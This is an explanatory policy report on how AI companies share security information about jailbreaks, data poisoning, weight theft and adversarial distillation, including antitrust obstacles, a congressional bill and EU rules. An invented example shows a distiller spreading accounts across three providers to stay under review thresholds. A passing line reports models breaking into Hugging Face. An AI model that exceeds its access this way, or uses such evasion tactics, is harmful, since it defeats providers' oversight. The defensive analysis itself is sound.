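All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum had spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on what they could exchange and what legal protection they needed, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. During that time, it also tried out briefings on members' published work, such as Anthropic's research on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

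The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Weaknesses are flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended behaviour. The Forum's examples include data poisoning and jailbreaks.
- Threats are attempts to get into a model without permission or to manipulate it. Members can exchange details of suspected attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

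The theft of weight files fits the definition of a threat. The Forum's examples do not include distillation. It probably counts as a threat if the distiller uses stolen keys or false identities, but this is less clear if a company opens an account in its own name and breaks the terms of use.

Members may use what they receive only for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. A company that gets jailbreaks from a rival can add them to its tests or train its own model to resist them, but can't use them to make the model better at, for example, selling insurance. The brief mentions no penalty for breaking these limits, so members have to trust each other or rely on terms that the Forum has not described.

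According to the Forum, the voluntary agreement gives members permission and a secure way to share information, but does not require them to share any.

### What the members have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged information of the kinds the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which are biology or cyber security requests that could serve an honest or a harmful purpose.

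By May the Forum had gone further, claiming in its brief that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". The Forum did not describe any of these improvements, so its claim is not good evidence that the exchange worked.

Neither document gives the number of exchanges or names a case, so outsiders can't tell whether any warning concerned poisoned data or stolen weights, how quickly warnings arrived, or whether one company sent most of them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had already noted in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) that the details of the agreement's use were unclear. The February update made some more kinds of information public, but outsiders could check little of it.

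Some of this secrecy is necessary, but publishing a yearly count of warnings in each category would help attackers very little and would show how active the exchange was.

### The exchange on distillation

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) gives the clearest example of a specific exchange. It reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation.

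Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, later told Congress that American antitrust law had made members take "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026 article in Just Security, quotes this testimony in support of a new law.

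The same article claims that American companies are not working together to stop distillation. That is too strong if Bloomberg's sources were right about detection. But Meserole's testimony suggests that even if the companies were sharing information about suspicious accounts, they had not agreed on what to do about them.

### A campaign spread over three providers

Imagine that a distiller wants three million answers in 30 days. It takes a third of them from Heron 2 and the rest from two rival models, Egret and Bittern, and opens 1,200 accounts with each provider. The average account's daily use is

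1,000,000 ÷ (1,200 × 30) ≈ 28 exchanges

That is too few to stand out, so the providers look for accounts that have something in common. The distiller has 200 payment cards, 40 network addresses and 500 prompt templates, and it uses all of them equally with each provider. The whole example is invented, including the levels at which a provider starts a review.

| What the activity has in common | At each provider | Level that starts a review | At all three combined |
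|---|---|---|---|
| The same payment card | 6 accounts | More than 10 | 18 accounts |
| The same network address | 30 accounts | More than 50 | 90 accounts |
| The same prompt template | 2,000 uses | More than 5,000 | 6,000 uses |

No provider's own figures would trigger a review, but the combined figures exceed all three review levels. Pooling is less powerful than this suggests, because it also raises honest customers' figures. A consultancy that pays for five accounts with each provider would have 15 on one card. If the providers tripled their review levels to allow for this, the distiller would again avoid review.

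Pooling works better if the providers look for combinations of signals. Many honest customers use one card for several accounts, and many share a network address, but far fewer do both and also send thousands of prompts from the same template to three different companies.

Sharing also helps if one provider has already caught part of the campaign. Suppose the distiller makes a mistake with Egret that lets Egret's developer identify 20 of the payment cards. Egret's developer sends the card details to Heron 2's developer. Those cards paid for 120 of the distiller's 1,200 accounts at Heron 2. Heron 2's developer can then look up the network addresses of the 120 accounts and search for other accounts that use the same addresses.

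If the distiller assigned accounts to addresses at random, the chance that none of the 30 accounts at a given address is among the 120 is roughly

(1 − 120/1,200)³⁰ = 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

A warning about 20 cards would therefore lead the developer to about 38 of the 40 addresses, and through them to about 1,150 of the distiller's 1,200 accounts.

A more careful distiller would pay more to use separate cards and addresses for each provider, which would make Egret's list useless to Heron 2's developer. The prompts might still match, unless the distiller also took its mathematics answers from one model and its programming answers from another. Sharing therefore works best against distillers who reuse their cards and addresses. Anthropic said in February that other companies had seen some of the same actors, which suggests that at least some distillers do.

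### What each signal gives away

According to Just Security, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested pooling account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Such signals help identify distillers, but they also reveal information about honest customers and the company sharing them, and each raises its own concerns.

| Signal | Privacy concern | Trade-secret concern |
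|---|---|---|
| Payment details | They can identify a person, who may be the victim of card theft | They show rivals who a company's customers are |
| Network addresses | An address can point to one household or to everyone at a university | They can reveal that a large business is a customer |
| Prompt patterns | Prompts can contain medical, legal or business secrets | They show what customers use a model for and how its developer detects abuse |
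| Timing and amount of use | They can reveal a person's working habits | Totals reveal how much business a company has |

Hashing often fails to hide the data that companies share. Each company would send rivals only the hashes of its suspicious card numbers, and a rival with the same card on file would get the same hash. But a company that receives a hash can often work out the card number by hashing every possibility. A 16-digit card number has only 10 million possibilities if the company knows the first eight digits, which can identify the bank, and the last is a check digit. Network addresses have the same weakness. There are about 4.3 billion addresses of the older but still very common kind, IPv4, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in well under a day.

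A better method is private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that lets two companies find the entries on both their lists without showing each other the rest. The Forum says it has legal and technical infrastructure for confidential exchange, but has not said whether that infrastructure includes anything like this.

Comparing hashes of prompts would not catch a distiller who varies each prompt slightly, because the hashes would never match. The companies would have to compare templates or some looser measure of similarity, and these reveal more of what customers wrote.

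Sharing can also spread one company's mistake to the others. If Egret's developer wrongly accuses a student who bought cheap access from a reseller, the student could lose access to all three models. Providers would do less damage if they treated a warning as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

A warning about poisoned web pages contains fewer customer secrets, but it reveals where a company gets its training data. A publisher that objects to AI companies copying its articles might use the warning in court. Heron's developer could reduce that risk by sending only the trigger phrase, though rivals would then have to search their whole datasets for it.

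### Why antitrust law makes companies cautious

Antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Exchanging information isn't illegal in itself, but rivals can use it to keep prices high. The American Action Forum, a think tank, cites Agri Stats, an information exchange for the meat industry. Agri Stats allegedly circulated sensitive data that helped producers raise prices and cut output, and it has settled with the US Justice Department.

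American courts automatically treat some agreements between competitors as illegal, especially price-fixing. They judge most others by the rule of reason, examining how the agreement harms and helps competition. Sharing a list of stolen payment cards is very different from fixing prices, but a lawyer still has to check what else the companies exchange and how they use the information.

Banks and other companies also worried that sharing information about ordinary cyber threats could violate antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, responded with a joint statement that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

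The 2014 statement left a gap, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) from FDD, a national security think tank. FDD writes that the agencies made an exception for information that could reveal business details or affect prices. Fighting distillation may require large amounts of user data and other information that companies use to set prices.

This risk depends on what the companies send. In the example with three providers, 20 card numbers were enough to expose nearly all the accounts at Heron 2, and they contain nothing about its prices. A spreadsheet of what each suspect bought and paid would be a much greater risk, and the companies could usually do without it.

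Congress went further than the agencies in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which states that private companies don't break antitrust law by exchanging certain cyber security information. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) explains that the law covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Details of a break-in at a developer's data centre would easily qualify, and stolen API keys probably would too. Thousands of ordinary questions from paying customers are much harder to describe as a cyber threat, and Just Security maintains that the law does not cover the new AI risks.

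Companies also have less official guidance than before. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors. They opened a joint public inquiry on new guidelines in February 2026, according to ProMarket, and were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

A company can ask either agency about a specific plan, but Just Security says an answer often takes months. A distiller can change all its accounts in that time. Lawfare adds that the mere possibility of enforcement can deter cautious companies, even if their plans are legal.

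The difference between identifying distillation and countering it probably matters under antitrust law. If Egret's developer sends a list of cards and Heron 2's developer decides for itself what to do, the two have exchanged information. If all three providers agree to refuse service to a reseller, that could look like a group boycott, which is much more suspect under antitrust law. The companies can therefore lower the risk by sharing evidence and letting each provider decide how to respond.

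### The bill in Congress

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a bipartisan bill to settle some of these doubts. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect companies that share information or help each other deal with six kinds of AI security risk.

One of the six dangers is the theft or weaponisation of AI, including distillation, by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security. Another is unauthorised access to a model. The other four are help with dangerous weapons, serious risks to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the other dangers.

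The bill would not protect every potentially useful exchange. If an American start-up with no connection to any of the four countries distilled Heron 2, a warning about it might not qualify. Just Security's list of the six risks does not name data poisoning, so a warning about a poisoned model would probably qualify only if it concerned a listed risk, such as a danger to critical infrastructure.

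A company that relied on the bill would have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and only to reduce one of these risks. It would also need internal controls to stop staff from using the information for other purposes. These conditions make the protection hard to abuse but less reassuring to cautious lawyers, because a company could still be sued.

Just Security argues that new guidance from the agencies would help but would not be enough, because it can't stop private lawsuits or protect companies from claims under state law. The argument is sound on that point, but the writers have a stake in the bill. They developed their own proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports it.

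The bill would also protect companies that agree to delay developing or releasing a model because of one of the six risks, provided that they notify the Justice Department first. This is far more controversial than exchanging warnings, because rivals who agree to sell less of something, or to sell it later, are restricting competition directly. The sponsors may have made it harder to pass the protection for exchanging warnings by putting both in the same bill.

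### The case for leaving the law alone

Not all lawyers agree that companies need a new law. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (September 2026) that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. He describes several existing routes, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

The Forum's exchange partly supports his view, because six of the world's most closely watched companies have shared jailbreaks and security vulnerabilities under current law, with lawyers involved from the start. But preparing for it took about a year, and a small company might not be able to afford that.

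The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts a related question in November. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of them oppose a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One expert warned of industries with a history of "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The same expert wanted the agencies to answer companies' questions promptly, so even opponents of an exemption accept part of Just Security's complaint.

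Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Court rejected that argument and held that antitrust law does not allow competitors to decide that competition itself is too dangerous.

The Chamber had asked about companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, not about companies that exchange security data, so the answers are weak evidence of whether the experts would oppose a narrow law for threat information. If anything, an expert who thinks the present law can handle an agreement to slow down should be even less worried about companies sharing a list of malicious addresses.

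The same confusion surrounds much of the recent political argument. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). All three were responding to the idea that companies might agree to limit how fast they develop AI.

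AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September 2026 lawsuit that also alleges a slowdown in AI development, coordinated by the four companies and possibly harmful to paying subscribers. The suit does not challenge the exchange of security data, so it offers no evidence that the Forum's agreement is illegal. But it illustrates Just Security's point that private plaintiffs can sue whatever the agencies think.

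### Channels through the government

AI companies can also warn the government about threats. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, explained to Congress in June that many of the leading developers have voluntary channels to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. These channels are bilateral, so a company that tells CAISI about a distiller has no guarantee that its rivals will hear of it. Companies also want to know when the government might have to disclose what they tell it.

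In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed an ISAC for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security, that would let companies exchange warnings with each other and with the government. According to FDD, an official at CISA, the department's cyber security agency, said in February 2026 that there was no timeline for setting it up. It does not seem to have launched by early December.

Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, arguing that people who already trust each other can start faster. He runs one of those channels, so his advice should be treated with some caution. His channel also has too few members to replace a sector centre. Neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up belongs to it.

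The US government has not yet designated AI as critical infrastructure, a status that would make a sector centre a natural next step for the industry. In August a report proposed that the government give AI this designation, which banking and energy already have, and put CISA in charge of helping to protect models and data centres. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) says the designation would give AI companies access to federal services and tools.

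The White House has so far left CISA out of its new AI task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said this could make it harder for the group to work with companies that run critical infrastructure. On 12 November the task force discussed standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cyber security information. It also considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, described these as possible approaches, not adopted rules.

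Congress extended the 2015 law in September, but only until 11 December 2026. Three dozen business groups have asked for another ten years, citing AI threats as a reason for urgency, according to *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026). *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks and utilities are among the industries that want Congress to attach the renewal to its annual defence bill.

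A long renewal of the law has been held up because Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that it include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The dispute has little to do with AI. If the law lapsed, companies could still exchange warnings, but they would lose its protection against certain lawsuits, and the 2014 statement would become more important again.

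A start-up like Heron's developer has few places to send a warning about poisoned pages or a suspected distiller. It can contact CAISI or call its rivals one at a time. The Forum said in February that it would test sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and it was still working on this in May. The Open Secure AI Alliance's proposed exchange, if it opens, could also take warnings from smaller companies.

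## Whether voluntary cooperation reduces the risk

The argument that AI security coalitions make models safer has five premises:

1. The companies face the same threats.
2. Once someone has made a defence, everyone else can use it at little extra cost.
3. Members adopt what they write.
4. The members control the routes that attackers use.
5. Someone keeps the shared tools working.

Rivals have a reason to cooperate because they face the same threats and shared tools are easy to copy. But cooperation reduces the risk only if organizations follow the published guidance and the tools still work.

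### Common threats and shared defences

AI companies differ in how much they could lose from model theft. Heron's developer gives its weights away and has no reason to guard them after release, whereas the developer of a closed model could lose most of its business if the model were stolen. Companies can also gain from a rival's security failures. If someone found a backdoor in Heron 2, some of its customers would move to Egret.

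The threats overlap much more for poisoning and malicious files, because developers share a web archive and many libraries. The first premise is therefore sound for those attacks but much weaker for weight theft.

Copying a defence costs almost nothing, but using it can be expensive because a company has to fit a scanner into its own systems and pay people to review the false alarms. Attackers can also download a public scanner and adjust a malicious file until it passes.

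Sharing can make everyone fail in the same way too. Suppose three developers each have a filter that misses one poisoned page in ten, and the filters' mistakes are unrelated. A page that fools one filter will probably not fool the other two. If all three developers switch to a single shared filter, a page that fools it gets into all three models. But if each developer runs all three filters, the share of poisoned pages that gets through is

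0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in 1,000. Real filters tend to make some of the same mistakes, and each extra filter discards more good pages, so the gain would be smaller in practice. Shared filters are still most useful when companies add them to their own. Safetensors avoids this problem because it leaves no place for commands in the file, so an attacker learns nothing useful by studying it.

### Whether companies do what they promise

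There seem to be no public figures on how many CoSAI members follow its papers. The closest evidence concerns eight voluntary commitments that the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make in 2023. Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included protecting unreleased model weights and sharing information about risks.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 75.6 percent, and settled the rest in discussion with the whole team.

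The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. The companies did worst on the commitment to secure model weights, averaging 17 percent. That commitment had three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three, and 11 companies met none. Only Anthropic reported having an insider-threat programme.

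One passage in the study gives the average weight security score as 22.9 percent, which must be a mistake. With 11 scores of zero and no score above 66.7 percent, the average can't be higher than 20.8 percent.

A score of zero means the researchers found no published evidence, so the company may still have protected its weights. Security teams have good reasons not to describe their defences. Some of the companies also had little to protect. Meta, for example, scored zero but gives away the weights of its Llama models, and Wang and colleagues accept that the commitment was a poor fit for some signatories. Still, each indicator was met by at least one company, which suggests the others could have published more without helping thieves.

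The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4 percent compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. No company outside the Forum scored any points on weight security. The Forum may have improved its members' conduct, but the scores would probably look similar if it had only selected careful companies, since it admits only those that already have a record of safety work. Amazon and Meta had been members for just seven months when the researchers stopped collecting evidence. One of the 30 indicators also gives credit for belonging to a body that shares information on risks. Forum members met it largely through their membership, but it accounts for only about three points of the gap.

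Nobody seems to have scored the same commitments again, but later reviews of other promises are not encouraging. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria. The scores were low, and many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

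In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a C+ in its safety index. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the evaluators said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that this began before governments had replaced the voluntary system with anything durable. The index covers safety in general, so a company could lose marks while protecting its model weights better.

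Competition is a plausible reason for the retreat. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that companies write their own commitments, choose how to measure them and can revise them alone. When one company lowers its standards, the market rewards others for doing the same. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

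Security can suffer in the same way. OpenAI was a founding member of both CoSAI and the Forum. But according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported that the company had ignored staff concerns about cyber security months before its models broke into Hugging Face.

Kaplan's complaint is as much an argument for coalitions as against them. A company that fears being the only one to spend money on security might agree to spend it alongside its rivals if it could check that they were spending too.

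### What a coalition could require of its members

A coalition could require members to sign every model they release, check the hashes of the datasets they download, or meet a specified RAND security level for their most capable models. An outside auditor could test compliance every year, and the coalition could publish the results and expel members that fail.

None of the four coalitions seems to do any of this. The Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria do not include an audit. The Forum has published a technical report on third-party assessments, so its members have at least thought about how outside checks could work. It could hardly pay for audits of six very large companies on its small budget, but it could require them to pay for their own.

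The payment card industry shows that companies can bind each other without a law. The big card networks wrote a common security standard, and shops that accept cards must meet it under their contracts. The largest shops need an outside assessment every year. This works because few shops can afford to stop taking cards. Losing a place in CoSAI would hurt an AI company much less. Hugging Face has more leverage over the people who upload models, as do cloud companies over developers who rent their machines.

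AI companies have accepted audits, but at the government's request. In September 2026 six of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. President Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to in December. Each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by the end of January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

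These audits may do little to address the problems that coalitions work on. The commitment covers what models can do, whether they behave as intended, and whether they break into other systems, so a company could pass with poorly protected weights. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but are not among the six signatories.

### Free riding and weak links

Whether audits would help depends on why a company fails to do its part. A company is free riding if it enjoys a shared defence without paying for it. Suppose the developers of Heron 2, Egret and Bittern can each put $6 million into a common system for finding poisoned web pages. Each contribution makes the system good enough to save all three companies another $4 million, including any that didn't pay. The numbers are invented. A company's gain in millions of dollars is

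4 × (number of companies that pay) − 6 if it pays itself

| How many of the other two pay | Gain if the company pays | Gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | 0 |
| One | 2 | 4 |
| Both | 6 | 8 |

If all three companies pay, each gains $6 million. But each company is $2 million better off not paying, whatever the others do. If all three decline to pay for that reason, nobody builds the system and they gain nothing.

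A company has more reason to share a tool it has already built for itself, because publishing the code takes little extra work and outsiders may send back corrections. This probably explains why so much of what the coalitions offer started as one member's donation. It also suggests that companies will be less willing to take on dull, continuing work such as maintenance.

Other defences can fail because a single participant is poorly protected. Suppose Heron 2's developer lets three cloud companies run the model, so a thief has to break into only one of them. Strong protection costs each company $2 million a year, and a theft would cost each of them $20 million in lost business. The yearly chance of a theft is 1 percent if all three have strong protection and 20 percent otherwise.

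| What the cloud companies do | Expected yearly cost to one company, in millions |
|---|---|
| It pays for protection, and so do both others | 2 + 0.01 × 20 = 2.2 |
| It pays, but at least one other doesn't | 2 + 0.20 × 20 = 6 |
| It doesn't pay | 0.20 × 20 = 4 |

Here a company has no reason to cheat if both of the others pay, because paying reduces its own cost from $4 million to $2.2 million. But if either of the others doesn't pay, the company wastes its $2 million. With these numbers, a company should pay only if it thinks there is at least a 53 percent chance that both of the others will.

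An audit alone could solve the cloud companies' problem, because each company wants to pay once it knows that the others have. It would not solve the poison filter's problem, because a developer is better off not paying even when it knows what its rivals are doing. Solving that problem takes a fee or a rule that keeps outsiders from using the result. The Forum has such a rule for its threat information, but open-source tools can't have one.

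### Routes that members do not control

NVIDIA's alliance drew criticism for lacking members such as OpenAI and Anthropic. How much an absence matters depends on the attack. If a developer outside every coalition trains on poisoned pages, this harms its own users but doesn't affect the members' models unless members build on the outsider's model or train on its answers.

Many companies build on outsiders' models, and a lot of those models are Chinese. The Next Web's *A Chinese model saved Hugging Face* says that the most capable open models come from China. It also notes that Z.ai was missing from NVIDIA's alliance, although Z.ai's GLM 5.2 had helped Hugging Face investigate the break-in. The OpenSSF signing format is free, so a Chinese developer can use it without joining anything. Sharing threat information would be much harder, because the US government has accused Z.ai and several other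 Chinese developers of distilling American models.

Individual uploaders, who publish a large part of the models on Hugging Face, are even harder to reach through a coalition. Most have probably never heard of CoSAI, and a persuasive paper will not change what they do. A hub could affect all of them at once by refusing pickle files or unsigned models, so the participation of one dominant hub matters more against malicious uploads than that of many developers.

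When a company's model weights are stolen, the business loss falls mainly on that company, so careful companies don't suffer much from a careless rival. The public is still at risk, because a criminal who wants a model that can help with cyberattacks will steal one from whichever capable developer has the worst security. Strong security at five companies does little to protect the public if a sixth, poorly defended company has a model that is almost as good.

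Distillers can also switch providers, though a different teacher model gives different answers. More importantly, much of their supply comes through resellers and data vendors, which have no incentive to join a coalition that aims to shut down their business. The fourth premise holds best where members own the route, as cloud companies do with their servers and Hugging Face does with its hub.

### Who keeps the tools working

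OpenSSL is the best-known case of companies relying on a tool they didn't support. Heartbleed, a programming mistake introduced into this encryption library in 2012, became public in April 2014. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim it was much longer, and get it back with extra data from the server's memory, possibly including passwords and secret keys. Millions of websites used OpenSSL, but it received only about $2,000 a year in donations.

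Less than three weeks after OpenSSL fixed the flaw, the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for open-source projects that the internet depends on. It promised to pay two full-time OpenSSL developers. This quick response shows that voluntary cooperation can rescue a neglected project, but it came only after a disaster, as one would expect from the free-riding example.

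The initiative chose critical projects and funded them. OpenSSF, which replaced it in 2020 and has 116 members, also runs working groups, writes specifications and trains developers. This can help thousands of projects that would never receive a grant, but their maintainers still have to do routine work, such as answering email, themselves.

Maintainers now get much more email. OpenSSL's security inbox, for example, went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. If we assume, for illustration, a modest four hours to investigate each message, the work would have grown from 36 hours a month to 280. That would occupy most of the time of two full-time developers, the number the fund promised OpenSSL in 2014.

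Poireault describes similar trouble elsewhere. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used download tool cURL, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because so many reports were worthless and written by AI. OpenSSF's Christopher Robinson says the bigger problem since the spring has been the number of genuine findings. In May, Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Many people were using the same AI tools and separately reporting the same flaws.

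A coalition is well suited to handling duplicate reports, because a single clearing house could merge 20 reports of one flaw before they reached the maintainer. Someone would still have to write the fix. Quincy Castro, security chief at Chainguard, told Poireault that banks had used frontier models to find weaknesses they were not equipped to fix.

At least five new initiatives promised help between May and July 2026, so companies are willing to pay when they feel threatened. But they tend to fund what their own customers need. A Red Hat engineer described Lightwell's mission as meeting the needs of Red Hat's enterprise customers, so an obscure library that only AI researchers use might get nothing from Lightwell.

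AI security tools are vulnerable to the same neglect. A scanner needs new rules whenever attackers find a new trick. It can also be a danger itself, because security tools often have access to source code and passwords. The theft of keys through LiteLLM began with a break-in at Trivy, a security scanner. None of the four coalitions seems to have promised to maintain its members' donated tools for a fixed number of years, so the fifth premise depends mostly on the donors staying interested.

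### Whether sponsors steer the work

Critics can argue that the companies that pay for coalitions shape common standards to suit their own products. For example, people from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer presented the OpenSSF signing format, and its default method has engineers log in through Google, Microsoft or GitHub, which Microsoft owns. If every publisher signed this way, the industry would depend on two companies' login services.

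Open licences answer this charge fairly well. The signing software also accepts a publisher's own keys, so a company that distrusts Google and Microsoft can avoid relying on either. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) describes NVIDIA's agent framework as an open-source tool for general use, which means a rival chipmaker may adapt it to its own hardware. Public repositories also make favouritism easier to spot, since anyone can see who proposed a change.

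But a licence only gives people the right to change the code. A small company could publish its own version of the CoSAI Risk Map with different labels, but nobody else would have to use them. Sponsors also decide which problems their engineers work on, and they break no rule if they neglect a weakness that embarrasses them.

The other charge is that companies use security to hinder their competitors, and open licences don't address it. NVIDIA's alliance asks regulators not to restrict open models, arguing that restrictions would concentrate "power, dependence and vulnerability in a few closed providers". The Next Web notes that NVIDIA, as a chipmaker, benefits from a market with many developers. Anthropic, which sells closed models, has used its evidence of distillation to argue for limits on chip exports. Those limits would hold back Chinese competitors and reduce NVIDIA's sales.

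Some companies whose own models are mostly closed still support open-weight models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed an industry letter in favour of them. Anthropic did not sign. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told CNBC that the debate in Washington was really about "whether or not to tolerate Chinese IP theft".

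A commercial motive doesn't make an argument wrong. Hugging Face did need an open model after the break-in and, if Anthropic's account is accurate, distillers did use false identities. But policymakers should treat a coalition's lobbying differently from its technical work, because anyone can test a signature format. Claims about which restrictions would make the world safer are much harder to check, and they deserve more suspicion when the company making them would profit.

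### Binding rules in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this work compulsory for high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to price life or health insurance. Article 15 mentions data poisoning by name and requires these systems to have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or the pre-trained components used in training. The same paragraph covers attacks on confidentiality.

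If the insurer used Heron to set health insurance prices in Europe, it would probably have to address the risk of poisoning in both its own claims data and Heron itself. The article doesn't specify a method or how much poison a filter has to find. It couldn't sensibly do so, because nobody can reliably recognise a planted page.

The insurer also has time before the rules apply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

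Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. For the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, these include adequate cyber security for the model and the machines it runs on. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), goes much further on theft than anything a coalition asks of its members.

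The code requires a developer to name the kinds of attacker its security should stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups, and to put suitable protections in place. The developer must describe these protections to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. It must also explain how well they match relevant guidance, and the code gives RAND's report on securing weights as an example. The developer may redact its description only where national security law requires it.

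According to ASIS International, the code's security measures also include independent outside reviews, action against insider threats and checks of training data for tampering. The developer must give the AI Office any available reports from those reviews. This arrangement is much closer to the audit that coalitions lack, although the public may never see the results.

A developer doesn't have to follow the code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Suppose Heron 2 is closed and a Chinese company releases a better open-weight model. Heron 2's developer could then stop following the commitment for Heron 2, since a thief wouldn't gain any dangerous ability that people can't already get from the open model. The developer would still lose its business if someone stole the weights, but the code is meant to protect the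 public from severe harm, not trade secrets.

| Rule | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Poisoning and confidentiality attacks on high-risk systems | Not yet in force |
| Cyber security duty for models with systemic risk | Protection of the model and its infrastructure | In force and enforceable |
| Security chapter of the code of practice | Theft, insiders, outside reviews, reports to the AI Office | In use by developers that have signed it |

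The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the EU gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. A developer can decline to sign the code and demonstrate compliance in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but the duty behind the code is still binding.

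Law addresses two of the coalitions' weaknesses. It applies to developers that would never join a coalition, including foreign ones, if they put their models on the European market. It also gives officials the right to ask whether a company has done what it said. But it doesn't keep free scanners working, and requiring a filter doesn't make it better at recognising poison. The rules could also miss smaller developers. If Heron is neither a high-risk system nor one of the most capable models, its developer has no specific duty under the Act to look for poisoned pages.

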